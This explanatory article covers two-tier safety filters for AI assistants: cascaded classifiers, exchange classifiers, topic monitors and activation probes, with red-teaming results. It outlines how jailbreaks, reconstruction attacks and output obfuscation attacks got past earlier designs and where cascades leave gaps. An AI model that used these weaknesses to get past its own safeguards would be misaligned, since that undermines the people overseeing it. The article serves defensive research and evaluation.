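# Two-tier safety filters for AI assistants and the use of real traffic to widen what they catch

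## Why does a deployed assistant need more than one safety filter?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model running inside a larger product. The companies behind these products train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run safety filters, which are separate programs that read what a user sends and what the model writes back, and can cut the reply off when the text breaks a written policy. A filter usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores text, in this case for whether it is harmful under the policy. In a two-tier filter, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious text to a stronger classifier that uses more. Developers then widen what the filter catches by turning attacks and misuse from production traffic (what real users send to a deployed assistant and what it answers) into new training data.

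### One request through the layers

When a user asks an assistant for help making a chemical weapon, the first safeguard is the model's own training. The model can draw on the whole conversation and refuse as it writes. Refusing takes no extra computation, since the same model would otherwise have answered. This is often enough for a plain request, but it is much weaker against a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of synthetic jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no filter around it, and the model refused only 14% of them. They deliberately chose strong attacks, so the figure describes determined attackers, not everyday misuse.

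An input filter reads the user's message and the conversation before it, and can block the request before any reply appears. But it has to judge the request without the answer, and many alarming requests get harmless answers.

The output filter reads the assistant's reply. Most assistants show their text as they produce it, so a filter that waited for the end of the reply would act too late. The one that Sharma and colleagues built rescores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word) and halts it once the score is too high. Text already on the user's screen can't be recalled, so the filter has to catch harmful content early. In their check on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the filter stopped 117 only after harmful content had got out. Software bugs can also delay the halt. During one round of testing, a flaw in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens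 after the filter had flagged the reply.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer adds by replaying a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which they paid outsiders to attack the system. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that obtained harmful help, was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the normally trained one. An input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is oddly low, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions so much that even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden answer.

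Meta, which publishes its models for anyone to run, has measured the same layers from the side of the harmless user. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports what happened when Meta put its Llama Guard 3 classifier around its largest model, for English prompts:

| Where the filter sits | Change in harmful replies | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | −76% | +95% |
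| Output only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These changes are relative to the model's own rates, so +102% means that wrongful refusals roughly doubled. The output filter protected nearly as well as the input filter while adding about a quarter as many wrongful refusals, which fits the point that alarming requests can have harmless answers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a test suite for cybersecurity risks, gives absolute figures for borderline security questions. Llama Guard wrongly refused 2% of them when it checked only outputs and 10% when it checked inputs as well.

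The layers described so far act within seconds on a single conversation, while the remaining ones are slower and cover more. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a later review in which software summarizes individual interactions, then examines the summaries for patterns across an account. This can expose, for instance, an automated propaganda campaign in which no single message breaks a rule. The review happens too late to withhold an answer the user has already read, but it can inform a decision to warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. Anthropic also uses a milder measure during the conversation, adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer its reply when a classifier flags, for example, a possible attempt to produce spam.

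OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement for the Astra model, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. The argument for combining these layers is that none is reliable alone and that they tend to fail on different things. The second claim is an assumption, and an attacker who knows the design will look for prompts that defeat several layers at once.

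### Why most flags are wrong

A classifier outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score is too high. At a given threshold, a filter has a recall, which is the share of harmful traffic it catches, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic it wrongly flags. Both can look excellent even when most of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong.

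Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, where an exchange is a user's message together with the assistant's reply and the conversation before it. A single filter with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% would stop 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its flag rate, the share of all traffic it stops, would be about 0.41%, and only about 2% of its roughly 4,095 flags would be correct.

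Harmless traffic outnumbers harmful traffic by nearly 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false flags. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, some forty times lower.

Moving the threshold does not get around this. It trades one kind of error for the other, as in this table, where the first and last rows use invented but plausible values:

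| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges stopped | Harmless exchanges stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 2% | 99 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| As above | 95% | 0.4% | 95 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold catches four more harmful exchanges but also flags 16,000 more harmless ones. Raising it flags 3,500 fewer harmless exchanges but misses 15 more harmful ones. These counts aren't enough to decide whether either change is worthwhile. That depends on the kind of harm, since missing 15 answers about nerve agents is worse than missing 15 insults.

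The assumed rate of one in 10,000 is hard to check because few rates have been published. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and hateful threats in 0.017%, or 400 and 170 per million. Those figures are old and cover other kinds of harm, and requests for help with weapons are presumably rarer. Even at 400 per million, only about 9% of the flags from the filter in the example would be correct.

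The same effect makes test results easy to misread. In Meta's tests on English replies, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones, and 94.7% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that roughly four in ten test replies were harmful. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.2% of flags would be correct. Real traffic is probably easier to classify than a test set full of borderline cases, so the true share should be higher than 0.2%, but it can't be worked out from the 94.7%.

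Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds of their first prototype for robustness above all, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That refusal rate is too high for a commercial product.

### From moderation tools to Constitutional Classifiers

Filters of this kind began as content moderation. In August 2022, OpenAI gave developers free access to classifiers that checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling*). OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a later version that also handles images.

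In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta argued that existing moderation services were a poor fit for assistants because they enforced one fixed policy, ran on small models, did not let customers retrain them, and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant supplying it. They instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and replies, keeping the rest for testing. The model takes the policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the rules by editing text, and it treats prompts and replies as separate tasks. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes a later version, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and also reads images.

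The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, had the narrower aim of stopping universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs many detailed answers in a row and cannot check any of them. A jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use to such a person, but one that works on nearly all of them makes the guarded model about as useful as an unguarded one.

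The name comes from the constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A language model without safety training used this list to write harmful and harmless prompts and replies. The researchers expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then added machine-generated attacks and ordinary harmless queries, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the data. The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge a reply from its opening words. During training it predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the training penalty adds up the errors of all those predictions. Late in training, its score at each token becomes the highest score so far in the reply. This matches how the filter works in use, where it ends a reply the first time the score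 crosses the threshold.

The prototype that refused 44% of traffic did hold up under attack. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break it. They could win up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got it to answer all ten in even half the detail of an unguarded model.

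To make a usable version, the researchers switched to a smaller classifier model, lengthened the list of harmless content and reset the two thresholds. They tried different pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

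Filtering increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations and is not statistically significant. It was also measured with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons; with the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method flagged around 1.74% of production traffic. The computation figure is an estimate based on token prices. Inputs in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so nearly all of the added computation went to reading inputs, almost all of them harmless.

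### What a single strong filter leaves unsolved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper, that these drawbacks limited how widely the company could deploy the design. The extra 0.38% of refusals amounts to 3,800 stopped exchanges per million, close to the false-positive rate in the worked example. A smaller classifier saves money but is a weaker filter: when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, robustness rose with size. It is therefore too expensive to run a trustworthy filter on every exchange, and the filters cheap enough for that make too many mistakes to be trusted with the final decision.

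Attackers also learn to get past filters over time. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its filtered model to the public for a week and left the classifiers unchanged. The classifiers held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which made the contest easier than real misuse in that respect.

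In later tests of the same two-classifier design, Cunningham and colleagues identified two classes of attack that got past it, reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. They counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities across 695,000 red-teaming queries. Using four of these, attackers got answers to every target question in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

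## How does a two-tier filter decide what to stop?

Engineers call a two-tier filter a cascade, because each classifier decides what the next one must examine. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the rule runs as follows:

1. The first tier scores every exchange.
2. If the score stays below a low threshold, the user gets the reply and the second tier never runs.
3. If the score goes above that threshold, the first tier passes the exchange up.
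4. The second tier scores the exchange again, and the filter stops the reply only if this second score is above a threshold of its own.

A flag from the first tier only triggers one run of the second tier, so the first tier can wrongly flag far more harmless exchanges than a filter whose flags end the reply. Anthropic's first tier sent about 10% of traffic to the second tier. A filter that refused 10% of all requests would be useless as a product.

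The researchers set the first tier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. They based the second tier's threshold on ordinary use, choosing the value at which that tier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat.

### What the cascade costs

The average cost of filtering one exchange is

cost = c1 + e × c2

where c1 is the cost of running the first tier once, c2 is the cost of running the second tier once, and e is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first tier sends to the second. Suppose the first tier costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of traffic. The cost is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would cost to run the second tier on everything. The first tier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share for their own system, which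 had roughly these proportions.

So the cheap classifier is the main expense, because it reads everything. This affects where further savings can come from:

| First tier's cost (second tier = 1) | Escalation rate | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 1/3 | 5% | 0.38 |
| 1/30 | 10% | 0.13 |

Halving the escalation rate saves little compute, while a first tier that needs a tenth as much cuts the total by more than two thirds. Anthropic later took the second approach, replacing its first tier with a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the assistant model's internal activations. A cascade with the original proportions stops being worthwhile only when the first tier escalates two thirds of all traffic.

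The two-tier system cost 5.4 times less to run than the earlier single classifier, but only part of this saving came from the cascade. A newer second-tier model and more efficient software would have cut the cost threefold even without a first tier. The cascade itself cut it by a further factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 predicted by the formula. The difference may be because the formula leaves out any overhead of running two classifiers instead of one.

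### What the cascade misses

Suppose again that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that the first tier has a recall of 98% and wrongly flags 10% of harmless exchanges. It sends 98 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones to the second tier. If the second tier stops 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, it stops 93 of the 98, so the cascade catches 93% of all harmful exchanges. Two of the seven misses never reached the second tier, so improving that tier would not catch them.

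The number of harmless exchanges stopped is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the second tier, running alone, would wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless exchanges, or about 4,000. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first tier's, only a tenth of those 4,000 would be escalated, and the cascade would stop 400. But if the same alarming words misled both classifiers, the first tier would escalate nearly all of the 4,000, and the cascade would stop about as many harmless exchanges as the second tier alone. The share of flags that are correct would be 19% in the first case and about 2% in the second. I expect real systems to be closer to the second case when both tiers have learned from the same data, though the published figures don't settle this.

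The 98% is less reassuring against attackers because it is an average over a test set, and a persistent attacker is searching for the other 2%. In a cascade, the attacker only has to get past the first tier, which is the weaker of the two classifiers. A developer could instead run both classifiers on every exchange and let either one stop the reply, so an attacker would have to fool both. With the proportions above, that would take 1.33 times as much compute as the second tier alone, or three times as much as the cascade.

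### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Both tiers of Anthropic's cascade are exchange classifiers, so they read the reply together with the prompt and the earlier conversation. The company's older design used an input classifier for the prompt and a separate output classifier for the reply, so neither read the two together.

Some replies can't be judged without the prompt. "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about fertilizer for tomatoes or about something harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack against the older design, and both exploit the fact that it judged prompts and replies separately. A reconstruction attack gets a harmful request past the input classifier by breaking it up. An output obfuscation attack makes the reply look harmless, sometimes to any reader who hasn't seen the prompt.

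An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, like an input classifier. As the assistant writes, the classifier scores the growing reply a batch of tokens at a time, using the whole conversation as context. Reprocessing the conversation for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system reuses its earlier results and processes only the new text. The researchers found that their ordinary input classifiers already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used them directly and needed no special training method.

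They expected this to help against reconstruction attacks because the assistant tends to reassemble the request when it starts to answer, so the classifier can recognize it. It should also make disguised replies easier to spot, since the classifier also has the user's request. But the advantage is limited, because many disguises are readable without the prompt and a better output classifier could catch those too.

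Getting past a filter in these ways also makes the model's answers less accurate. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that combined both classes. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets a dangerous answer this way may therefore get a wrong one. But one attack lowered accuracy much less than the other, and the researchers expect attackers to find ones that lower it even less.

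The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Anthropic had built its older output classifier from a small internal model, and now a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 had to read the replies as well. Anthropic tried a cascade because of this extra compute.

### Twenty vulnerabilities in 1.5 million queries

Anthropic tested all three designs with the same kind of paid red-teaming it used on its first classifiers, this time with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A language model graded the answers.

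| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% range for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-tier cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |

The last column is not from the paper. It gives the standard (Poisson) range of underlying rates that are compatible with each count.

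The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older design, but the ranges overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about one time in four. The corresponding figure for the two-tier cascade against the older design is about one in nine. It falls to about one in thirteen if the exchange classifier and the cascade are pooled, because both read whole exchanges. There is a good argument that reading whole exchanges should help, and these counts are some evidence that it does, but the evidence is too weak to convince a sceptic.

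The results are even weaker evidence on whether the cascade is as robust as the single exchange classifier. The two rates are nearly identical, and the researchers describe them as matching. But with only two failures for one system and five for the other, the data are consistent with the cascade being anywhere from six times harder to break to ten times easier.

These calculations also assume that every query had the same independent chance of success. In practice, a few skilled people probably found most of the vulnerabilities, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

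The rounds also differed in ways that adjusting the counts can't correct. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted money from partly successful attacks towards universal ones. It gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made successful attacks easier to develop. It also stopped counting their queries against a credit allowance, which encourages casual attempts. These lower the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the system safer. I can't tell which of these effects was larger.

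The systems differed in more than their design. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the other two systems guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers think this matters little because the classifiers were the main source of robustness in earlier work. A more serious problem is that they built the cascade's second tier from Claude Haiku 4.5 but the single exchange classifier from the older Haiku 3.5. A better second tier could have hidden a loss caused by the first tier. To measure that loss, Anthropic would have to test the same second tier with and without the first.

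Success on all eight questions was rarer still. Four strategies achieved it against the older design, and one did against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours of searching. Nobody in the bounty programme achieved it against the cascade, but expert attackers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade therefore makes a universal jailbreak harder to find, perhaps too hard for most people, but a well-equipped team can still find one.

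### Sorting by topic first

OpenAI uses a different first-tier test in its filter for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT released in July 2025 that can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to the agent's system card, or safety report, the first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the text is about biology. If it is, the second tier, a model that reasons before answering, decides which category, if any, the reply falls into on a written list of biological threats. The categories separate help with weapons, detailed help that could serve either medicine or weapons, and general scientific explanation. The filter covers all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final output.

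It is easier to tell whether a text is about biology than whether it is harmful. A first tier that checks only for the topic should escalate a request about a virus even if the attacker gives an excuse nobody has seen before. But it also escalates every student's question about cell division. A topic classifier covers only its own topic, so chemistry or cybersecurity would need another one, and it can still fail if an attacker disguises the subject.

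OpenAI published test results for each tier:

| Tier | What it has to find | Recall | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Risky content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two recalls come from different kinds of test, so their product, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous biology the filter catches. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on text resembling production traffic, with machine-made labels, after choosing a threshold that gave at least 95% recall. The classifier missed 4% of texts about biology of every kind, and a detailed request about a pathogen is probably easier to recognize than the average biology text.

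The reasoning monitor scored 83.8% on a deliberately hard test set labeled by biology experts. The set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. The monitor should therefore do better on ordinary misuse, but it could do worse against an attack designed to beat it.

The topic classifier's figures also give a rough escalation rate. It finds 96% of biology conversations, and 73.7% of what it escalates is biology, so it escalates about 1.3 conversations for every one that is about biology. If biology made up 2% of traffic, the second tier would read about 2.6% of traffic. That is well below the 10% in Anthropic's cascade, but OpenAI has not published biology's actual share of traffic.

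FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent before release. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. FAR.AI also warned that monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools could become a single point of failure, because the safeguards relied heavily on it.

OpenAI used the same two classifiers for the reasoning versions of GPT-5 later in 2025. The GPT-5 system card repeats the recall figures from ChatGPT agent and says OpenAI ran no new tests of the filter, because the classifiers had not changed. But the classifiers now screen the output of a different model, which may phrase dangerous answers differently, so the old figures can't show whether the monitor catches them as often.

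The GPT-5 card also explains how a slow second tier can avoid delaying everyone. When flagged users reach the model through another company's software, OpenAI may hold back the model's replies until the monitor clears them. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model writes and interrupt the reply if something harmful appears.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to cybersecurity. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a conversation monitor among the cyber safeguards, and for Astra OpenAI added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity. A system can also send a flagged request to a weaker model as a fallback instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, monitors for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. A user whose request is wrongly flagged then gets a weaker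 answer instead of none.

### Reading the policy at run time

Most of the classifiers described so far learn their rules in training, so a new rule requires new training data. Llama Guard is the exception because it reads its policy along with the text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can run. They also read the policy along with the text, but they reason about how it applies before giving a verdict.

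Reasoning through a policy for every exchange would be slow and expensive, so a model of this kind fits best in the second tier. If a developer adds a rule about a new type of financial fraud, the second tier can apply it the same day, but only to the cases that reach it, and the first tier has not been trained to flag that fraud. The developer still has to retrain the first tier or lower its threshold. A topic classifier avoids this problem when the new rule falls within its topic, because it already escalates everything on that topic.

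### Letting the first tier block

In Anthropic's cascade, the first tier can clear an exchange but can't stop one. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a design called GuardChain, in which the first classifier can do both. It gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and GuardChain blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and allows those that score below 0.35. Prompts that score in between go to a stronger classifier. The first classifier relies mostly on word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor, while the stronger one is a small neural network that needs a graphics processor. GuardChain checks prompts against a list of suspicious text patterns before it uses either classifier.

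This saves a lot of computation on familiar material. When the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, only 1.9% of them reached the neural network. But the full pipeline scored lower than the lightweight classifier alone, with an F1 of 0.911 against 0.968. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and its maximum is 1. The pattern list seems to be responsible, since adding it alone to the lightweight classifier lowered the score to 0.909. The list decided about 18% of the prompts before they reached a classifier, and no later stage could correct its mistakes.

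The results were much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues trained the cheap classifier on four collections of prompts and tested it on five others. It gave 72% of the attacks a score low enough to count as confidently harmless, so GuardChain let them through without consulting the neural network. The pipeline's F1 was 0.573, against 0.981 for the neural network alone. (The F1 scores need care here, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.985.)

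A classifier based on word frequencies gives almost no weight to words missing from its training data, so it scores an attack in new vocabulary much like an ordinary prompt. GuardChain, however, assumes that its first-tier classifier will give uncertain cases a score near the middle. Widening the band helped somewhat; with a band from 0.45 to 0.55, the F1 was only 0.478. Anthropic's one-sided rule can fail in the same way because it also lets through anything the first tier scores low. Its first tier is a language model and should handle new wording better, but a low threshold helps only if a new attack looks at least slightly suspicious.

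Allowing the first tier to block also brings back the problem that, when harm is rare, most flagged exchanges are harmless. More than half of the prompts in GuardChain's main test set were attacks. The published figures for the first-tier classifier imply that, at its usual threshold, it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless prompts. In a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, it would flag about 26,000 harmless exchanges and catch 96 harmful ones. GuardChain would escalate some of the flagged exchanges, but it would block those with the highest scores without further review.

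Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied a rule that sorts prompts into three bands by how likely they are to be harmful. Jev, a model that answers a developer's written question with a probability, estimates that likelihood. If it is below 0.3, the assistant's reply goes straight to the user. If it is 0.9 or higher, the filter blocks the prompt. In between, the assistant writes a reply, Jev also scores that reply, and the filter releases it if the score is below 0.5.

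They tried this with a small open model on 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous:

| Rule | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts needing a reply check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Block from 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Three bands, original settings | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Block from 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Three bands, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

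"Answered" means only that the user got a reply that was not a refusal. One of the researchers read 40 replies that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

With its original settings, the three-band rule refused far fewer safe prompts than a single threshold of 0.5. But raising the single threshold to 0.765 matched that refusal rate and let through fewer harmful prompts, without checking any replies. After retuning, the three-band rule did slightly better than the single threshold, by about five prompts out of 720, but the researchers had chosen the new settings on the same prompts they used to measure the result.

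The reply check was weaker than the second tier of a normal cascade because the same model, Jev, ran both checks and because it classified the reply without the prompt. Exchange classifiers fix the second weakness. At the original settings, the reply check stopped 13 replies, six of which were safe.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari then chose settings on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The single threshold and the three-band rule each answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of safe ones. The three-band settings that did best on the first 60% had no middle band, so Jev never checked a reply.

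## How can every exchange be screened at almost no cost?

In the first cascade that Anthropic built, the classifier that screened every exchange used about 77% of the compute. Any separate classifier, however small, has to process text that the assistant has just processed. A probe avoids this repeated work by using numbers that the assistant has already computed.

### What a probe reads

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, the activations, and the next layer takes them as its input. The model uses them to predict the next token and normally discards them afterwards. But they also carry information about what the text means, including signs of whether it is harmful. A probe turns them into a probability of harm:

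p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. This gives a raw score z, which can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%. Training a probe means finding good values for W and b, without changing the assistant.

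Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe would need on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assumed the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe on all of these layers has about 188,000 weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. The gap is so large that the assumed layer sizes don't need to be exact.

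Only a company that runs the model can use this method, because customers who use the model over the internet see its text but not its activations. The probe is also specific to one model. In the worst case measured in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a model update raised an unchanged probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

### Scoring every token with labels for whole exchanges

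A probe that screens a reply as it is generated has to score it after every token. The simplest way to train one is to have it predict from each token's activations whether the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made two changes to this method.

They first averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens prevents a single alarming word from deciding the result. Suppose a history essay names a nerve agent, and the probe gives that token a raw score of 8 and each of the 15 tokens before it a score of −2. Without averaging, the probability of harm at that token would be 99.97%. The averaged score is −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. Text about making the agent should keep producing high scores, so its average will rise. During a live reply, the system uses a running average weighted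 toward recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The other change addresses a problem with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges and don't mark the token at which an exchange becomes harmful. Suppose two exchanges both begin "I teach chemistry and I'm preparing a lesson on laboratory safety." One continues with a question about storing acids, and the other with a request for a chemical weapon. Until they diverge, their text is identical, so their activations are too, and the probe has to give both the same score. But the training labels mark the shared opening as harmless in one exchange and harmful in the other.

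The standard training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when it is "harmless", where p is the probe's estimated probability of harm. For two identical openings with opposite labels, the total penalty is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the probe to give an ordinary sentence about a chemistry lesson a 50% chance of being harmful. A filter that acts as soon as a score crosses the threshold would escalate many ordinary openings, unless the developer raised the threshold and missed more real harm.

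To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave each token's penalty a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently scores it:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the standard penalty, y is the label for the whole exchange, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. When τ is very small, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. The researchers set τ to 1.

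Suppose the probe scores a token in the teacher's opening at −3 and a token in the later weapons request at 3. If these were the only two tokens, equal weights would put 98% of the penalty on the opening token, and training would wrongly push its score up. The new weights are 0.25% for the opening token and 99.75% for the later one, which reduces the opening token's contribution to the penalty about 200-fold. The probe can then keep scoring the opening as harmless. But it would still incur a penalty for scoring the entire exchange as harmless, because the weights add up to 1 and the exchange is labeled "harmful".

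In a harmless exchange, the same rule penalizes false alarms. If one token out of 1,000 scored 3 and the others −3, that token would get 29% of the weight instead of the 0.1% it would get if all tokens counted equally. This suits a streaming filter, because one high score is enough to interrupt a harmless reply. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores would not have worked, because a confident "harmless" score on the teacher's opening would again have counted heavily against the probe.

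The researchers tested these changes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and using both reduced it the most. The method also beat the training rule from Anthropic's earlier output classifier. That rule relied on the highest score so far, which sends the training signal through only one token at a time and can make learning difficult.

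The best probe read all the model's layers and let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more. It did better than the first-tier classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the second-tier classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, when all three were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If the probe is used as a first tier, these extra flags mostly add work for the second tier.

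### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the raw scores of pairs of classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. This combination also outperformed the cascade's two separate classifiers working together, which take more compute to run.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. If the two scores have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of r, averaging them leaves (1 + r)/2 of the error variance. In two invented examples, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 95% of the variance, so the second classifier adds almost nothing, while a correlation of 0.3 leaves 65%. When the researchers compared how the classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges, the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the two separate classifiers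 agreed with each other.

One plausible reason is that an assistant has to work out what a disguised request means before it can give a useful answer, so its activations may reflect the real meaning even when a smaller model reading the same text misses it. The test doesn't establish this. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. But combining the probe and the Haiku classifier with equal weights worked nearly as well, so the overstatement is probably small.

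In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates it if the score is above a threshold. The system then runs the separate classifier and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a toxicology student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The probe gives the exchange a raw score of 2, or a probability of about 88%, so the system escalates it to the classifier, which gives it −4, or about 2%. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about 33%. Anthropic has not published its threshold, but if the threshold were 0, the student would get the answer.

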